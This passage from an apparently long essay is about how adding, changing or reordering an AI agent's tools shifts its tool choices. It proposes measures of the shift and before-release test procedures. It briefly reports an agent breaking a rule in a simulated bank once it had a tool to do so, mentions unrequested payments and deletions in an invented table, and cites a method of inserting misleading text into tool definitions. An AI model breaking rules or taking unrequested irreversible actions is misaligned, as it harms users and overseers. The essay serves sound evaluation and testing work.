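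2. The agent's choices depend partly on the list, even where the lists differ in ways that are irrelevant to the request.
3. So the test results do not by themselves predict the agent's choices in use.

### Testing the premises

Tools can change between releases for most agents that connect to other people's servers, since maintainers often rewrite or withdraw them. This doesn't happen when an agent's developer supplies every tool and changes them only with a new release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it essential that the tested agent work roughly as the one in production does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats tools as part of the system under test, because the software around a model can determine whether an ability appears.

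The second premise is well supported for models that read all the options in one input. An unrelated label typically changed Jev's odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a second copy of the right tool sometimes made small open models stop choosing that tool. The evidence on current frontier agents is thinner, and most of it measures average success or calls to the added tools rather than choices among the old ones.

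The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Test results can still predict behaviour in use if the developer adds a limit on how far the choices have moved. For one request, let p(t) and q(t) be the probabilities of tool t with the tested list and the list in use. The share of choices that has moved is

d = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|.

The probability that the agent chooses a right tool for the request changes by at most d, whichever tools are right. In the earlier example where a weather tool moved a tenth of the agent's choices, d is 0.10. If a developer establishes that d averages at most 0.02 over a set of requests, a tested accuracy of 90% with the old list becomes 88% to 92% with the new one. Estimates of d from a few runs are biased upward because noise alone makes the shares differ. The net flip rate avoids this bias.

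### Replies to the argument

Claude Opus 4.8 called a planted look-alike in only 3% of runs, and 500 irrelevant tools left GPT-5.4's average success unchanged, so the best models may shift so little that d hardly matters. But greater ability doesn't guarantee greater stability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, in which accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers rephrased instructions, reordered data fields and caused simulated faults but don't mention adding tools, and the newest models came out later. A developer can treat a strong model's stability as a plausible hypothesis and test it on the agent in question.

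Many shifts are also swaps between equivalent tools, and some calls don't affect the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents that work with images with and without their tools. It found that the versions without tools often scored about as well, and that few problems were solvable only with tools. For such an agent, a different call will often leave the answer unchanged. Selection shifts are therefore less of a problem for predicting the agent's answers than for predicting which company receives the user's data or how much the calls cost.

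Agents can also recover from a wrong call, though in the tests with planted look-alikes, recovery rates ranged from 18% to 82% across models. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can spread and compound over later steps. Recovery is of limited use after a payment or deletion because the harm may be done before the agent detects the mistake.

A good agent should respond to new options, and *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes one that didn't respond enough. Researchers gave three new visual tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained mainly for text, and tested it on 100 questions. It relied mostly on its original tools, while two general-purpose models readily used the new ones. A test that rewarded unchanged choices would have favoured Tongyi, which is a good reason not to aim for zero shifts. But when an agent rightly switches to a better tool, its old test results become an even poorer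 guide to its later choices.

### How small shifts add up

If a task involved 20 tool choices and each had an independent 5% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Chance that a choice changes | 5 choices | 20 choices | 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

It is doubtful that choices change independently, because one cause can affect many of them. If a host renames the mail tool, every step that searches mail may change while steps in other tasks stay the same. With 20 choices per task, an average change rate of 5% per choice can therefore affect very different shares of tasks. If the changes all fall in one task out of 20 and affect every choice there, only 5% of tasks contain a change. If each task contains exactly one change, every task is affected. If the rate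 is 9% in half the tasks and 1% in the other half, and choices within each task change independently, about 52% of tasks contain a change.

There is a version of the calculation that doesn't need independence. Let h(i) be the chance that choice i changes, given that every earlier choice stayed the same. Then

P(at least one change) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

To estimate h(i), a developer has to test the model with both tool lists from the same point in a recorded task, because a different choice at step 3 would give the model different results to work from at step 12.

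Noise adds up in the same way. Suppose two runs with the same list differ at 5% of steps, and two runs with different lists differ at 7%. Over 20 steps, 64% of the same-list pairs and 77% of the different-list pairs would differ at least once. A developer who saw only the 77% figure would greatly overestimate the effect of the new list.

A changed step doesn't always change a task's outcome. If 64% of tasks contained a change and one in ten of those went from success to failure, the success rate would fall by 6.4 percentage points, minus any tasks that went from failure to success. But even a small loss matters to someone who uses the agent every day. When users need consistency, Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that several attempts all succeed. If the success rate falls from 95% to 93%, the chance that an agent handles ten independent invoices without a failure drops from 60% to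 48%.

### Reading preferences from an agent's choices

If an agent uses the mailbox owner's search tool instead of a third party's in 90% of runs, it may prefer to keep data with one company, or it may favour the first tool on the list. Even a preference that persists when the list is reordered can depend on which other tools are present, as Gemini 3.5 Flash's preference for detailed descriptions did.

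Before concluding that an agent has a fixed ranking of tools, a researcher should reorder the list, add copies of tools and remove competing ones. If these changes reverse the agent's choice, the researcher can report only what it chose from the lists tested.

The same caution applies to conclusions about safety. An agent may ask before paying a bill because its test list had a convenient tool for asking. An agent can also break a rule once it has a tool for doing so, as happened in the simulated bank. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about a model's tendencies, and calls for more work on how the surrounding software affects such tests.

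### Comparing old and new tools question by question

*EvoVAU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a paired comparison using an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about unusual events in videos, such as accidents and thefts. The model that chose the tools stayed the same, while a second model proposed new or revised tools in each of ten rounds.

After each round, the researchers ran the agent on the same 200 questions and compared its answers with those it had given using the previous tools. They counted corrections (wrong to right) and regressions (right to wrong). They accepted a proposal only if overall accuracy rose and corrections outnumbered regressions among the questions on which the agent tried to call a new or modified tool.

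Two of the ten proposals were accepted. One added a tool that finds sudden changes in the picture, and the other a tool that reads visible text. The three original tools stayed in place. Accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, a net gain of eight questions, all from questions on which the agent called a new tool. Accuracy on the remaining questions did not change, although new correct answers could have offset new errors.

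The sixth proposal raised overall accuracy, but the researchers rejected it because corrections didn't outnumber regressions on questions where the agent had called the changed tools. The net gain must have come from questions where the agent called none of those tools. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have accepted the proposal and probably attributed the gain to the wrong cause.

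The researchers tested the agent with the final set of tools on four benchmarks totaling 13,278 questions. On questions where the agent called a new tool, accuracy rose on every benchmark, by up to 4.9 percentage points. On the remaining questions, accuracy rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool's description can influence planning and tool choice even if the agent never calls the tool, because the description remains in the model's input.

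The agent also used the original tools differently. It searched for clips and browsed the video's captions on fewer questions, but on two benchmarks it inspected individual frames on many more. Some of this change may be justified, since a tool that finds a sudden movement can replace a search and give the agent a reason to look more closely. The comparison also can't fully separate noise from the effect of describing a tool that the agent never calls. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero and fixed its seed, but repeated runs can still differ. Running the agent a second time with the original tools would show how much of the change was noise.

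### Approving tools one at a time

A company that reviews each tool separately can answer questions such as whether the tool's code is secure or which data it can read. These reviews don't establish how an agent will behave when it can use any combination of approved tools, because a harmless tool can change how the agent uses another. Testing every combination is impractical, since 30 tools can form over a billion lists. Testing all 435 pairs may be feasible, but it would miss effects that appear only with three or more tools.

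A tool can also change after it is approved. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a provider's edit reaches every agent that shares the tool, although the provider can't adjust those agents. Even an edit that a reviewer thinks improves the wording may not improve results. When they tried part of DRAFT, an earlier method that rewrites tool descriptions to help agents, completion on simulated phone-company tasks fell from 29.5% to 25.6%, a statistically significant drop. The same method made no significant difference on airline and retail tasks.

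A reviewer can avoid part of the problem by basing approval of each tool on the worst call an agent could make with it. If a payment tool itself rejects transfers above $1,000, that limit holds however the agent's choices shift. Reviewers should approve the agent's behaviour only for a specific tool list, and test it again if the list changes substantially.

### Finding the cause of a fault

Suppose the agent pays Ana's invoice twice on the day after someone connects a calendar service. The service could be the cause even though the log shows no call to a calendar tool, because the new tool definitions were in the model's input when it chose to pay again. Noise, a silent update of the model or a change in the invoice data could equally be the cause.

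According to *Chronicle* (2026), rerunning a request rarely reproduces a failure because model output can vary even with randomness turned off, tools may read data that has since changed, and retries can alter how often a step runs. The paper's solution is to record a run, then execute new code at chosen points and supply everything else from the record. Full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically in 20 repetitions, without calling a model.

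Full replay can't show whether the calendar service caused the second payment, because it reuses the model's recorded choice. To find out, the developer should restore the record up to that choice, then run the model live many times with the old list and with the new one. If the model pays twice in 6% of runs with the old list and 9% with the new, about a third of the failures with the new list are more than the old rate would produce, but nobody could tell whether the original fault was one of them. The developer would also need about 600 runs with each list for that difference to be twice its standard error.

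### Testing a new list before release

A developer can extend the before-and-after test for retrievers to the whole agent by comparing the agent's tool choices under the list already tested with its choices under the replacement list.

1. **Fix the requests.** They should include common requests, past failures, rare requests with serious consequences, and some that need no tool. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures are enough to start with, though detecting small effects takes more.
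2. **Save both lists and label the new tools.** The saved definitions should be exactly those that the host sends.
3. **Repeat every request with both lists.** Each run should start from the same clean state. Alternating between the lists makes it less likely that a silent model update will affect only one of them.
4. **Vary the order.** Some runs should put the new tools at the end, and others should use the order that the host will really use.
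5. **Record retrieval and selection separately.** The log should show the shortlist as well as the agent's choice, including a choice to call nothing.
6. **Count shifts, errors and high-consequence calls separately.** A high-consequence call is one that spends money, deletes something or sends data to someone new, for example.

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, while Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task 30 times with each list. The table shows an invented result for 50 requests, each run ten times with each list.

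| Count out of 500 runs | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool missing from the shortlist, wrong choice | 10 | 30 |
| Right tool on the shortlist, wrong choice | 25 | 30 |
| Second of two equivalent tools chosen | 40 | 110 |
| Unrequested payment or deletion (also counted as an error) | 0 | 2 |

Accuracy falls from 93% to 88%. Retrieval accounts for four of those five points, so the developer should look at the shortlist first. Increased use of the second equivalent tool doesn't affect accuracy, but it may affect cost or privacy. Two unrequested payments or deletions are too few to establish a higher rate, but they are a good reason to read the logs of those runs before releasing the new list.

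Each request accounts for ten of the 500 runs, so the runs are not independent evidence. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore use a paired permutation test. In the test's simplest form, a program randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each request's results and recalculates the difference in average success, repeating this thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, noise is unlikely to explain it.

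It also helps to run the agent again with the old list. In the same study, one optimisation method returned the retail tools exactly as they were, yet the agent's score was 0.92 percentage points lower than before. A real effect of that size would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

Some published methods cover parts of this test. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) changes one tool's documentation, leaves the others alone and reruns requests that succeeded before, to catch new failures. A developer who copies this should also rerun those requests with the old documentation, because if every request succeeds 90% of the time, about a tenth of the earlier successes will fail on the next run even with no change. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes removing a random tool, reordering the list and inserting misleading text into a definition. None of these operations adds an irrelevant tool, but that would be an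 easy and useful extension.

### When guidance calls for a retest

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) states that developers should retest an agent after any change to its components, including new or changed tools. Anthropic similarly recommends running automated tests on each change to an agent. OpenAI's *Add evals to your AI application* describes running regression tests before changes to a model, prompt, retrieval system or agent take effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a new model version, changed prompts or retrieval rankings, and major document updates as reasons to rerun a fixed set of tests, but not a changed tool list.

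OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report which tools the model had and any changes to the setup between evaluations. It cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which re-evaluated models after changing its tasks and testing software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says test conditions should reflect conditions of use as far as practical. It leaves the evaluation of agents to other documents, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

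Guidance differs on whether to grade an agent's tool choices or only its results. Anthropic warns that requiring a fixed sequence of calls penalises valid solutions that the test's designers didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests checking logs for whether the agent picked the right tool. A developer can grade the result and also record the choice, without counting every change in choice as an error. This also helps the developer tell whether an edit has improved an agent or merely changed its behaviour, which OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* describes as difficult.

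Rules to retest after each change work only if the developer knows about the change, and users and maintainers of outside servers don't have to announce theirs. A host could detect these changes by computing a fingerprint of the tool list at each step, which is a short code that changes whenever the list does. It would then compare that fingerprint with the fingerprints of the lists the developer has tested. If a retriever builds a different list for every request, the fingerprint should instead cover the whole catalogue and the retriever's settings.
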